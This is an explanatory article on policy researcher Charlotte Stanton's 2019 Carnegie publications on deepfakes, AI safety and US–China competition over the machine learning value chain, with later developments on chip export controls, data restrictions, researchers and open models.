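# Charlotte Stanton on US–China technology competition and artificial intelligence

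## Who is Charlotte Stanton, and what did she publish on AI and competition between states?

Charlotte Stanton is a policy researcher who studies how advanced technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect relations between countries. She was the first director of the Silicon Valley office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank based in Washington, and a fellow in its Technology and International Affairs Program. She has five known Carnegie publications, all from 2019. Two of them, both co-written, deal with competition between states and are her contribution to the debate over US–China technology rivalry: an article on the geopolitics of machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) and an interview about AI and the world economy. The other three concern faked video and AI safety.

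### Career and the Carnegie office

Stanton came to AI policy from development and climate work. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Charlotte Stanton*, she worked for the United Nations, based in Kenya, before she turned to research. While there she persuaded officials in Uganda and at the UN to back a randomized controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decides who receives a measure. It was the first such trial in the $3.4 billion portfolio of the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, and *Science* published the results. At Stanford University she earned an interdisciplinary doctorate and co-authored five peer-reviewed articles across public policy, applied economics and sustainability science. She also held research posts at the Carnegie Institution for Science (a separate body from the endowment), where she studied whether California's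 climate measures worked, and at the University of California, Berkeley, where she studied AI's medium-term policy consequences. Her Carnegie writing follows most directly from the Berkeley post, but her older interest in measurement is also evident in the August 2019 study, which compares countries using things that can be counted.

The Carnegie Endowment had been building ties with the technology industry for some years. In May 2016, Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies hosted the first Carnegie Forum on Technology, Innovation and International Affairs, an invitation-only event that brought together two former secretaries of state and LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman. In *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017), Carnegie named Katherine Charlet, a former Defense Department official for cyber policy, as the first director of the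 program Stanton belonged to, and announced that the program would add initiatives on AI and biotechnology to its existing work on cybersecurity.

A formal statement of the Silicon Valley office's purpose is hard to find, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) makes the general aim clear enough. Carnegie wanted the program to "bridge the gap between innovation and policy" and thought its presence in regions where new technology originates would help. Charlet worked with teams in Silicon Valley, Brussels, Beijing and New Delhi. In practice, the office gave Washington-based Carnegie access to Silicon Valley companies, and its best-documented activity is a series of private meetings with social media platforms. The office was probably small, since Carnegie did not count it among its six global centers.

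It is unclear how long the first office lasted. Stanton's profile shows that she has left Carnegie but gives no date. In September 2021, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) announced that its next president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, would "reopen a West Coast office, in Silicon Valley", which implies that the first one had closed by then. Carnegie California opened in Palo Alto in June 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) presented it as a new office and program.

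### The setting and the five publications

Relations between Washington and Beijing worsened throughout this period. In July 2017, China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. A trade war began in 2018, and Carnegie's economist Yukon Huang spent part of that year, by Carnegie's account, explaining to policymakers in both capitals why neither could win it. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign buyers that American firms may not supply without a license. This is an export control, a government rule that forbids the sale of certain goods, software or knowledge abroad or requires a license for it. People also began to speak of decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade, investment, research and staffing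 ties between the American and Chinese economies. The phrase "arms race" was common enough that Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued against it that December in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, a commentary that Carnegie files under Stanton's own program. They thought a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better. Stanton and her co-authors wrote before the controls that dominate the subject today. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, dates a new era of competition to late 2022, when the Biden administration issued its first wave of semiconductor export controls and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the policy of those years as containment, with limits on China's access to advanced chips and expertise.

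Her five publications appeared in this order:

- 28 January 2019: Stanton's *How Should Countries Tackle Deepfakes?* (2019), a question-and-answer piece on fake video and audio, by her alone.
- 15 May 2019: Stanton's *Joining the Partnership on AI* (2019), a short statement on AI safety and synthetic media, also by her alone.
- August 2019: *What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics*, an article with Vivien Lung, Nancy (Hanzhuo) Zhang and other co-authors on the steps that turn raw data into a sellable AI product, and on which countries invest in them.
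- October 2019: *The World Isn't Ready for AI to Upend the Global Economy*, an interview with Steven Weber as her co-author.
- 15 November 2019: *The Legal, Ethical, and Efficacy Dimensions of Managing Synthetic and Manipulated Media* (2019), by Stanton, Kadri and colleagues, a set of four memos that Carnegie had commissioned.

There is no known separate piece by Stanton on export-control law, decoupling or the openness of research, and no known interview, talk or press quotation from 2018 to 2021 in which she discusses them. The lack of spoken remarks is weaker evidence, because remarks on panels often go unrecorded. Her published views on rivalry between states therefore come from the August and October texts, which express her co-authors' views as much as hers.

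### Deepfakes

In the January piece, Stanton defined a deepfake as a highly realistic video or audio recording, made with AI, of someone appearing to do or say something they never did. The algorithm takes example videos of two people, an impersonator and a target, and generates a new video in which the target moves and talks like the impersonator. More examples make the result more convincing. People with little or no technical skill could already make deepfakes with user-friendly tools, and Stanton expected deepfakes to cause trouble in elections, diplomacy and stock markets. Her main real example was a crude fake, posted by a Belgian political party, of President Trump criticizing Belgium's stance on climate change. Viewers could dismiss it fairly easily, but it still drew hundreds of outraged comments. She also discussed the "liar's dividend", a term coined by the law professors Robert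 Chesney and Danielle Citron. As the public learns about deepfakes, a person caught behaving badly on a genuine recording can more plausibly claim that it is fake.

Stanton suggested that governments could define which uses of deepfakes are inappropriate, giving social media companies a standard for policing their platforms. They could also pass a "deepfakes information sharing act", modeled on the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under such a law, a platform that found a malicious fake could warn other platforms before it spread to them, and warn news agencies before it reached the mainstream news. At the very least, governments should fund research into forensic detection, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was already doing. The piece uses the term "arms race" for the competition between techniques for making fakes and techniques for detecting them, rather than for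 competition between states.

China comes up once, in a comparison of what governments had done so far. Stanton put the European Union ahead because its disinformation strategy called for an independent network of fact-checkers. In the United States, members of Congress from both parties had asked the director of national intelligence to look into foreign use of deepfakes. She called China "an interesting case to watch" because she had seen no official expression of concern there, while the state news agency Xinhua was trying out digitally generated news anchors. Her observation was soon out of date, because Chinese regulators issued rules before the end of 2019 that required labels on AI-made audio and video.

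The rest has aged unevenly. The telltale signs she listed, such as odd patterns of blinking or breathing, were flaws in the software of the time. Her call to define unacceptable uses has held up better, at least for sexual images. The US Take It Down Act, as Tech Policy Press notes in *AI Impact Summit Commitments Must Counter AI Unreality in Politics*, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and the EU's AI Act requires certain platforms and users of AI to label synthetic media. Her warning about elections is harder to judge. Stanton wrote of a "shrinking window of opportunity" before deepfakes caused a catastrophe. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares forecasts of this kind with the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could take part, and concludes that panic is premature.

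### The private meetings of 2018 and 2019

While governments considered the matter, the companies had to decide what to do with the videos they already had. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube did not want to rule on what was true, Axios reported in *Big Tech's timid deepfake defense* (2019), a reluctance Citron called a "cop-out". The platforms relied on existing rules against, for instance, nonconsensual pornography or election manipulation, so a doctored clip that broke none of these could stay up.

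Carnegie brought the two sides of this problem together in private meetings ahead of the 2020 presidential election. Stanton and colleagues report that more than 100 experts from three dozen organizations, inside and outside Silicon Valley, attended. They developed definitions of "inappropriate" election-related media and playbooks for responding to it. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, dates the meetings to 2018 and 2019 and thanks Stanton along with "more than three dozen" platform representatives, technologists and other experts. His count may be lower because it covers a core group rather than everyone who came to any meeting.

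Stanton is listed first on the collection of memos, but the arguments in them are those of the people who signed them. Thomas Kadri, a legal scholar, explained why her idea of having countries define inappropriate uses would be difficult to carry out in the United States. An outright ban on synthetic and manipulated media would violate the First Amendment, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most liability for what their users post while leaving them free to remove what they like. The decision about what to allow was therefore largely up to the companies, which helps explain why Carnegie was meeting with them.

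The philosophers David Danks and Jack Parker proposed that the companies treat any such media intended to influence the 2020 election as ethically problematic unless someone can show that it serves a more important interest. A clear label would reduce that burden of proof but not remove it, because people struggle to remember which things they saw were fiction.

Megan Metzger reviewed the evidence on remedies, most of it from research on older kinds of misinformation. Facebook claimed that showing an item less often cut its spread by about 80 percent. WhatsApp's limits on sharing slowed content by a factor of about ten, but the most viral items still reached everyone. In one experiment, the label "rated false" reduced belief more than "disputed" did. Metzger cautioned that people remember pictures better than words, so corrections that work on text may work less well on video.

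It is difficult to establish how much the meetings changed. Carnegie, which organized them, wrote that the definitions "have informed platform content moderation policies", but it named no company or rule. In September 2019, the Carnegie Endowment (2019) was still telling election campaigns that it was unclear how Twitter handled fake videos. Twitter announced a policy on synthetic and manipulated media on February 4, 2020, according to CNAS's *Faux News Articles and Social Media Posts Will Haunt This Election* (2020). The dates are consistent with a connection to the Carnegie meetings but do not prove one.

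The discussions most clearly influenced Bateman, who says they gave his own work a starting point. He examined ten ways criminals could use synthetic media to cause financial harm, including by driving down a company's share price, as Stanton had feared. He was less alarmed than Stanton had been in her January piece, concluding that individuals and firms could suffer but that the stability of mature financial markets was not in serious danger.

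### AI safety and the Partnership on AI

Stanton's May 2019 statement marked Carnegie's entry into the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016 and that includes researchers and civil society groups. In the statement, she uses "AI safety" to mean the research and regulation that seek to ensure AI systems "reliably perform as desired". This covers accidents, in which a system fails at its task, but not deliberate misuse. She treats synthetic media as a separate problem.

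Stanton held that the risk of accidents could be reduced only through technical standards and governance mechanisms, and she called cooperation among technical experts, civil society and governments "essential" for creating them. The need was growing as AI entered critical military and energy systems. Her short statement does not explain why all three groups were needed, but a plausible reading is that engineers know how such systems fail, while governments command the armies and regulate the power grids that will use them, and a defense ministry is not bound by standards that engineers agree among themselves. The Partnership already had the technical experts and civil society groups, and Carnegie offered experience with governments and the dealings between them.

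Civil society's role is the least defined in this scheme. It is clearer in her passage on synthetic media, where journalists, civil society organizations and platforms would work together to maintain public trust in authentic recordings.

Governments that need common standards for military AI may also be rivals, with reasons to keep quiet about how their systems work and where they fail. Stanton does not raise this difficulty, and the statement mentions neither China nor the United States. Pascal and Hwang addressed it seven months later, writing that the two countries would have to find a way to talk and cooperate on AI even as they competed.

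## Where did her 2019 study place the United States and China in AI?

Stanton, Lung and colleagues (2019), in *What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics*, placed the United States and China together in the top group of countries and did not rank either above the other. They divided machine learning into five steps and based the grouping on where in the world each step happens.

A value chain is the sequence of steps by which companies turn raw materials into a product they can sell. In machine learning, the raw material is data. Companies collect data, store them, prepare them (by cleaning, formatting and labeling), train an algorithm to make predictions from them, and build the predictions into an application. For each step, the authors chose one or more proxy measures, which are numbers researchers can count in place of ones they cannot. They called these measures useful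 but imperfect.

| Step | What the authors counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Mobile device users | no figure | 1.22 billion |
| Data storage | Hyperscale data centers | 40% | part of a 20% share with Japan and the UK |
| Data preparation | Science graduates, 2016 | just over 0.5 million | 4.7 million |
| Data preparation | Mechanical Turk workers, 2018 | 75% | no figure |
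| Algorithm training | Highly cited patent families | 28,031 | 691 |
| Algorithm training | Sales of FPGA chips, 2016 | 96% | no figure |
| Algorithm training | Sales of GPU chips, 2017 and 2018 | 100% | none |
| Application development | Mobile app developers | 29% (North America) | 33% (Asia and the Pacific) |

### Collecting, storing and preparing data

The authors counted mobile users because phones and tablets overtook desktop computers for web access in 2016. India came second to China, with 0.44 billion users. The endnotes cite separate sources for smartphone and tablet users, so the totals probably count people with both devices twice. A bigger problem is that the measure shows where data arise, not who holds them. An Indian who searches with Google adds to an American company's data but is counted under India.

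A hyperscale data center is a very large facility with thousands of servers. The 40 percent figure for the United States comes from a bulletin with a worldwide count of 430, so the American share is about 170. The authors describe these as sites in the United States "or owned by U.S. companies", which can include sites abroad. In an endnote they concede that it is unclear who can draw value from an American-owned center in another country, since that depends on the laws of the countries involved.

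Data preparation needs two kinds of worker. Data scientists clean and format the data, and the authors estimated their supply from the number of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. India had 2.6 million of these, again second to China. The method assumes that roughly the same proportion of such graduates become data scientists in every country, but evidence from two months earlier suggests that they do not. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford University, testified in June at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). He cited a count by the Chinese company Tencent of 39,200 people working in AI in China and 78,700 in the United States. China produced eight or nine times as many such graduates a year as the United States but had half as many AI workers. The number of graduates each year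 need not match the total number of workers, but here it ranks the two countries in the wrong order.

Data labeling is the less skilled part of the work. People mark examples by hand, such as by sorting photographs of faces into male and female, so that an algorithm can learn the difference. To locate these workers, the authors used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, which they called the largest source of data labelers. India supplied 16 percent of Mechanical Turk's workers and Canada 1.1 percent. China is not among the countries they list.

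That absence is very weak evidence about China, because Chinese companies can hire labelers at home without going through an American website. The investor Frank Chen estimated that a small American AI company with $10 million would spend $2 million on labeling, and that the same work in China might cost a quarter or a tenth as much. His estimate appears in a report by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO (2019), which the authors used for patents. Labeling was probably one of China's advantages, but the study's measure could not detect it.

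### Patents and apps

China held the most machine learning patents, including the most in deep learning, the fastest-growing branch of the field. To measure quality, Stanton and her co-authors also counted highly cited patent families, each a set of applications, often in several countries, that cover one invention. On this count the United States led China by about forty to one, and Japan (6,221), Germany (931), the United Kingdom (778) and South Korea (758) ranked between them.

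The ratio exaggerates the gap. WIPO calls a patent family highly cited if later patents cite it at least 20 times, and sorts families by the office where the applicant first filed. A German company's patent therefore counts as American if the company first filed it in the United States, although the authors write that the United States "owns" these patents. Older patents have also had more time to gather citations, and China's office overtook the American one in first filings only in 2014. American patents also tend to cite many others, including earlier ones by the same company. Still, Ding's testimony gave a separate reason to doubt the quality of Chinese patents. Applicants also filed in another country for only 4 percent of the inventions they first filed in China, compared with 32 percent for the United States and 40 percent for Japan.

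Under the patent chart, Stanton and colleagues mistakenly cite a bulletin about contract chipmakers that contains nothing on patents. The links in their text lead to the WIPO report, which ranks the United States, Japan, Germany, South Korea and China in the same order as the chart, so only the source note seems to be wrong.

App developers are the weakest proxy for comparing the United States and China. The figures are from 2014 and cover whole regions, so they don't show China separately from Japan or India. Europe's share was 30 percent, between those of the other two regions.

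### Who controlled the chips

Algorithm training also needs chips that can do trillions of calculations quickly. The study covers two kinds, graphics processing units (GPUs) and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). GPUs have many small cores that do the same calculation side by side, which suits neural networks. FPGAs have circuits that a programmer can rearrange after manufacture. The authors call both essential for training, but a paper they cite, Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), explains that FPGAs had mostly been better at running finished models than at training new ones, so the GPU figure matters more.

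American companies sold 96 percent of the FPGAs and all of the GPUs. According to the study, however, factories in Taiwan, South Korea and China made about 80 percent of these chips. Taiwan made three times as many as the other two combined, which works out to about 60 percent of world output.

These manufacturing figures are rough because their source, IC Insights' *Pure-Play Foundry Market Surges 11% in 2016 to Reach $50 Billion!* (2017), covers all contract chipmaking, including chips that have nothing to do with AI. It gives the Taiwanese company TSMC alone 59 percent of that market. The estimate for Taiwan is still about right for the industry as a whole. *Foundry Capacity Investment Led Taiwan and China*, from the trade body SEMI, puts the island at over 55 percent of the world's contract capacity for the larger, 300-millimeter silicon wafers. Hwang notes that Nvidia, which had 72.8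 percent of the GPU market in late 2017, relied on TSMC for much of its high-performance production.

Control of the chips was therefore split. American companies owned the designs and had the customers, but most of them had no factories, and an advanced one could cost up to $20 billion. If production in Taiwan had stopped, they would soon have had little to sell. TSMC depended on designs and orders from abroad. China was weak in both design and manufacturing, and its main contract chipmaker, SMIC, had only about 6 percent of the market. The study's description of America's "almost unchallenged leadership" in some key components fits design and sales, but not manufacturing.

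### Why both countries were fast movers

The study sorted countries by how many steps they invested in. It listed only the United States and China as fast movers, which invested heavily in most or all of the steps. Moderate movers concentrated on particular steps. Germany, Japan and Taiwan focused on equipment such as data centers and supercomputers, while Australia and South Korea focused on research and education. Slow starters, which included most developing countries, had not yet invested significantly in any step.

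China could rank alongside the United States despite its weakness in chips because it led in several other areas, with the most mobile users, science graduates and patents. The United States had the most data centers, the best-selling chips and the most-cited patents. The authors wrote that both countries were sure to "medal in the so-called race to win AI".

The study's grouping of countries is less precise than its figures make it look. It sets no threshold for heavy investment and gives no spending totals by step, relying instead on counts of people, sites and sales. It never says where India belongs, though India came second in mobile users, science graduates and Mechanical Turk workers. Taiwan ranks as a moderate mover even though neither fast mover could easily have done without its factories. Counting steps misses how important a country can be when it does one thing that no other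 country can.

In his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ding instead asked who was ahead. He thought people exaggerated China's strength and said China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." in AI. In 2016, other researchers cited Chinese AI papers 15 percent less than the world average and American ones 83 percent more. He also discussed the free software tools that developers use to build AI systems, which the five-step chain leaves out. According to a Chinese government paper, 66 percent of this software had its main developers in the United States and 13 percent in China. China did lead in some areas, and its AI start-ups received 48 percent of global AI start-up funding in 2017, compared with 38 percent for American ones.

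In July, Ding warned in an interview for *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) that misinformation about China could push the United States into misguided policy. His view is compatible with the study's, because a country can invest in every step and still be behind in the most important ones. But a reader who remembers only the three groups will think the two powers were closer than the patent and chip figures indicate.

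### The missing step: computing power

Computing power has no step of its own in the chain, because the steps are things companies do to data and they use computing power in several of them. Chips come under algorithm training, and hyperscale data centers come under data storage, where Stanton and her coauthors treat them mainly as places to keep data. They never estimate how much computing power each country has.

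Hwang had criticized this kind of omission the year before. He argued that most writers on AI mentioned computing power only as what had made recent breakthroughs possible, and overlooked how it affects who can build AI and where. He expected the training of the most complex models to stay in a few data centers, run by those who could afford them, while finished models spread to phones and other devices. His paper also examined ways computing power can substitute for data. To the extent that it can, China's lead in data collection matters less and America's lead in chips matters more. Stanton and her co-authors cite Hwang for facts about the chip industry but do not discuss this argument.

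### The balance in 2025 and 2026

The United States still has a large lead in data centers. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, it had 5,427 in 2025, while China had 449, fewer than Germany or the United Kingdom. These totals include ordinary data centers as well as hyperscale ones, so they do not show whether the 40 percent share has changed. They also do not reflect size, and a single new AI site can hold more computing power than many older ones together.

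The split between American chip design and Taiwanese manufacturing has become sharper. Nvidia's products now provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. China's Huawei has a small but growing share. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, though its American expansion began operating in 2025.

China has gained most in research. In 2024 it received 74.2 percent of AI patents granted worldwide, against 12.1 percent for the United States. The United States still leads in citations to AI patents granted since 2010, with 51.9 percent against China's 29.8 percent. The gap is far smaller than the forty-to-one ratio of 2019, partly because these figures count all citations and not only the most successful patents. Stanford HAI adds that inventors everywhere prefer to cite patents from their own country and that the link between citations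 and technological impact is disputed. Ding's point about papers is also weaker now. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2021, 64 had American authors and 33 had Chinese authors. By 2024 the numbers were 46 and 41.

The 2019 study did not compare AI models, which are now the most direct evidence of who is ahead. American organizations released 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese organizations released 30. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on a public leaderboard in early 2026, while the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 39-point gap means users would prefer the American model in about 56 percent of direct comparisons.

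However, leaderboards cover only models that the public can use. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (December 2026) that Anthropic had three unreleased models, the latest well ahead of its best public one, and that OpenAI also had an unreleased model. The American lead may therefore be larger than the rankings show, unless Chinese companies are also holding back their best models.

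The United States probably has a bigger advantage over China in computing power than in models, partly because algorithms are improving. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same level of ability. At that rate, a result that takes 36 units of computation today will take one unit in two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly saving at 16 to 60 times, based on the models that reached each level with the least computation. Such savings helped the Chinese company DeepSeek train its V3 model despite American limits on chip exports. The final training run took 2.788 million GPU hours, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, or about two months on 2,000 chips.

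Leading companies benefit from the same progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that recent gains in ability have come mainly from better algorithms. 机器之心 reported his colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, less than outsiders tend to assume. Chips still matter, because Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company with more of it can test more ideas. But the importance of algorithms makes the algorithm training step harder to measure than it was in 2019. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and researchers can't infer those models' methods from patents or graduate numbers.

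## Which parts of AI did she think governments could keep within their borders?

Stanton thought governments could keep some of the ingredients of AI at home, including data, specialized chips and skilled people, but not the science behind it. She set out this view with Steven Weber, a political scientist at Berkeley who had also co-written the August study. Weber and Stanton (2019), in *The World Isn’t Ready for AI to Upend the Global Economy*, compared machine learning to the steam engine and wrote that its basic science "cannot really be controlled or contained". Pieces of the value chain were another matter. They named five things a government could do:

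- restrict the export of data
- restrict access to specialized hardware, which runs machine learning systems far more efficiently than ordinary chips
- restrict the movement of the most talented researchers and engineers, for instance through visas
- encourage or discourage markets for certain machine learning products
- bring some technologies out of private companies and back into the public and defense sectors.

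Weber and Stanton called limits on researchers "feasible" and a return to the public sector "possible, though not easy or cheap". They describe what governments can do, but do not recommend any of the measures or say which country should use them against whom. The ideas may owe more to Weber than to Stanton, since Carnegie's note on him refers readers to his book *Bloc by Bloc* for a longer discussion of the same issues.

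### Why AI would not spread as manufacturing had

During globalization, goods, money and ideas crossed borders more easily, and companies spread their production over many countries. Weber and Stanton quote Sam Palmisano, the former head of IBM, who wanted work to move to wherever people could do it best. They thought AI was developing differently, and wrote that "no law of nature" made it spread equally to every country. This was partly because economic nationalism was rising around the world, and partly for reasons specific to AI. A government that expects a lasting advantage from the technology has little reason to share what its companies and scientists know. AI also has direct military and intelligence uses, and governments had become wary of letting large data sets fall into foreign hands.

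This is a better reason to think governments would want to keep AI within their borders than to think they would succeed. AI companies often have commercial reasons to sell, hire and build abroad, much as manufacturers did, so a government that wants to contain AI may have to overrule its own companies.

Weber and Stanton thought governments were now readier to keep parts of AI within their borders. In the 1990s and much of the 2000s, they wrote, many people in the technology sector had persuaded policymakers that the digital world was separate from governments and that technology would bypass state power. They called this a "naive notion" and were glad that it had mostly gone. Policymakers now had "no excuse" for letting the sector go its own way. Stanton comes no closer than this in her published work to giving a view of Silicon Valley companies' politics, and she criticizes no particular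 company here.

Their history gives the industry too much credit. In the Carnegie paper *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, Harrell (2025) describes how American officials argued from the late 1990s against other governments' plans to restrict data flows. The officials believed an open internet would spread American values and help the American companies that dominated it. Leaving the internet open was therefore also a government policy, which Washington could change when its interests changed.

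### The two examples from 2017

The August study had already given two examples of governments protecting their AI investments. Stanton and colleagues wrote that China passed a law in 2017 requiring foreign companies to store Chinese customers' data in China, and that the US Committee on Foreign Investment, which reviews foreign takeovers, had blocked a Chinese investor from buying a leading American chipmaker. They didn't name the law or the company, and got some details wrong.

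The law is almost certainly the Cybersecurity Law, which China passed in November 2016 and put into force on June 1, 2017. It is an example of data localization, a legal duty to store data in the country where companies collected them. The study makes the law sound stricter than it was. In the translation by DigiChina, a Stanford project, *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2018), Article 37 covers operators of "critical information infrastructure" without distinguishing between Chinese and foreign ones. They must store personal information and important data in mainland China, but may send these abroad if their business truly requires it and they go through a security assessment. A foreign company could still analyze the data inside China. However, the law's definition of critical infrastructure includes communications, finance and public services, so many foreign companies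 could not have been sure that the rule did not apply to them.

The chipmaker was probably Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon company that designs FPGAs, the reprogrammable chips that the study counted. President Trump blocked the sale on September 13, 2017, on the committee's recommendation (Gershberg and Schenck, 2017, *President Trump Blocks Chinese Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor Corporation*). The buyer, a private equity fund with Chinese government backing, had offered $1.3 billion. The word "leading" overstates Lattice's position, since it had 3 percent of the FPGA market in 2016, by Hwang's figures, while Xilinx had 53 percent.

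The study suggested that the decision could also help American companies compete. The White House did not give that reason. It cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role in the deal, the security of the chip supply chain and the US government's use of Lattice products.

### Chips

Hardware has become the most important test of the 2019 argument. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips or equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department tightened the limits.

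The second Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. By August it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That December, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent. Weber and Stanton had described hardware limits as a way to keep an advantage at home, but the administration was now also using them to raise money.

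Some chips reach China despite the rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Lawmakers worried about companies in Southeast Asia that buy chips and pass them on, and about Chinese companies that use chips in other countries over the internet. A rule about shipments does not prevent this remote use, because no chip enters China. Weber and Stanton had written of restricting "access" to hardware, which is closer to what an effective control would have to cover. According to Harrell, the United States has drafted rules that would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

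In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) described a new tool for detecting smuggling, a new compliance chief and a new board committee on export controls. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that government and industry would have to work together. He had an interest in saying so, because lawmakers were investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was passing chips on to China. Still, his point is plausible, since a manufacturer does not control what happens to a computer after several resales.

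The hearing also showed divisions in Washington. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profit before national security and asked "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix (2026) in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Yet Trump had called Huang twice while Huang was briefly not chief executive, and Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Mollman and Feldman (2026) also reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee had authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not agree to testify.

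It is hard to say how well the controls have worked. The United States has a bigger lead in computing power than in models, as one would expect if governments can contain hardware better than ideas. But it already led in chips and data centers in 2019, so it would probably have had a lead in computing power even without the controls.

### Data

In 2019 China was the obvious example of a country that kept its data within its borders. The United States has since begun to restrict data transfers too. In 2024, Harrell writes, Congress passed a law and President Biden issued an executive order limiting certain data transfers to China. A Justice Department rule under that order took effect in April 2025.

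The American measures are mainly a defense against spying. Information on where people go and whom they know is useful to an intelligence service, and data brokers sell it in bulk at low prices. Harrell is also concerned that China could use American data, such as genetic data, to train its AI systems. He points out that Chinese law requires companies to help the government's intelligence services. However, a public list of major hacking incidents since 2006 appears to include none in which Beijing clearly relied on a large Chinese technology company.

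Export limits make such data more expensive and harder to get, but China can still try to steal it. The limits also do little to restrict access to the text that developers use to train language models, much of which is on public websites. Weber and Stanton did not distinguish between kinds of data. Their claim is strongest for medical, genetic and location records, which companies or public bodies hold privately and can refuse to sell.

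### Researchers

Visa restrictions are easy to impose, but while refusing to sell China a chip leaves it with one chip fewer, a Chinese researcher who is refused a US visa will probably go on working in China or a third country. In May 2020 the first Trump administration barred graduate students and researchers with ties to China's military modernization. This may have protected particular secrets, but a broader ban would have given China more of the talent that the United States wanted.

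China already keeps more of its researchers than it did in 2019. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that, among the top group of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference, 28 percent worked in China in 2022, up from 11 percent three years earlier. The American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. However, few of those who had settled in the United States seem to have left. Carnegie researchers followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 were still at American institutions. The change therefore probably has more to do with where younger researchers begin their careers.

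A government can stop its own AI researchers from leaving more easily in China than in the United States, where such an attempt would face strong legal and political objections. Weber and Stanton do not discuss this difference, and their only example is visas.

### Markets and open models

Both governments have used access to their markets to favor their own technology. Harrell describes how China restricted the American company Micron's memory chips in some critical networks in 2023 and announced a year later that it would phase out Intel and AMD chips in government computers. It reportedly ordered state-owned companies in critical sectors to replace foreign software by the end of 2027. China let Tesla test advanced self-driving features only after Tesla agreed to work with the Chinese company Baidu on data and mapping. The United States drafted a ban on Chinese self-driving cars. Measures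 like these are fairly easy to enforce because a government can see which products are on sale within its borders. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* adds that the amended law has a passage on AI covering data resources, computing power, ethics and the monitoring of risks.

Weber and Stanton did not mention trained models, which have turned out to be among the hardest parts of AI to keep within a country's borders. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and no government can recall the copies. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American models. Hwang predicted this spread of trained models in 2018.

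American companies keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. This is also a form of containment, but it depends on the companies' decisions and security. The companies do not all agree on this approach. Nvidia's Huang told the Senate that open models matter to America's "freedom to innovate" and help researchers examine AI for safety. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favor open models, since the people who run them need chips.

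### The public and defense sectors

The American government has gained influence over the work of leading AI companies without making any of them part of the government. The clearest example in late 2026 involved cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked them to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

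VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". Such reviews give the government some of what Weber and Stanton had in mind without the expense of taking over the technology. The companies keep their staff and models, but the government has a say in what they release.

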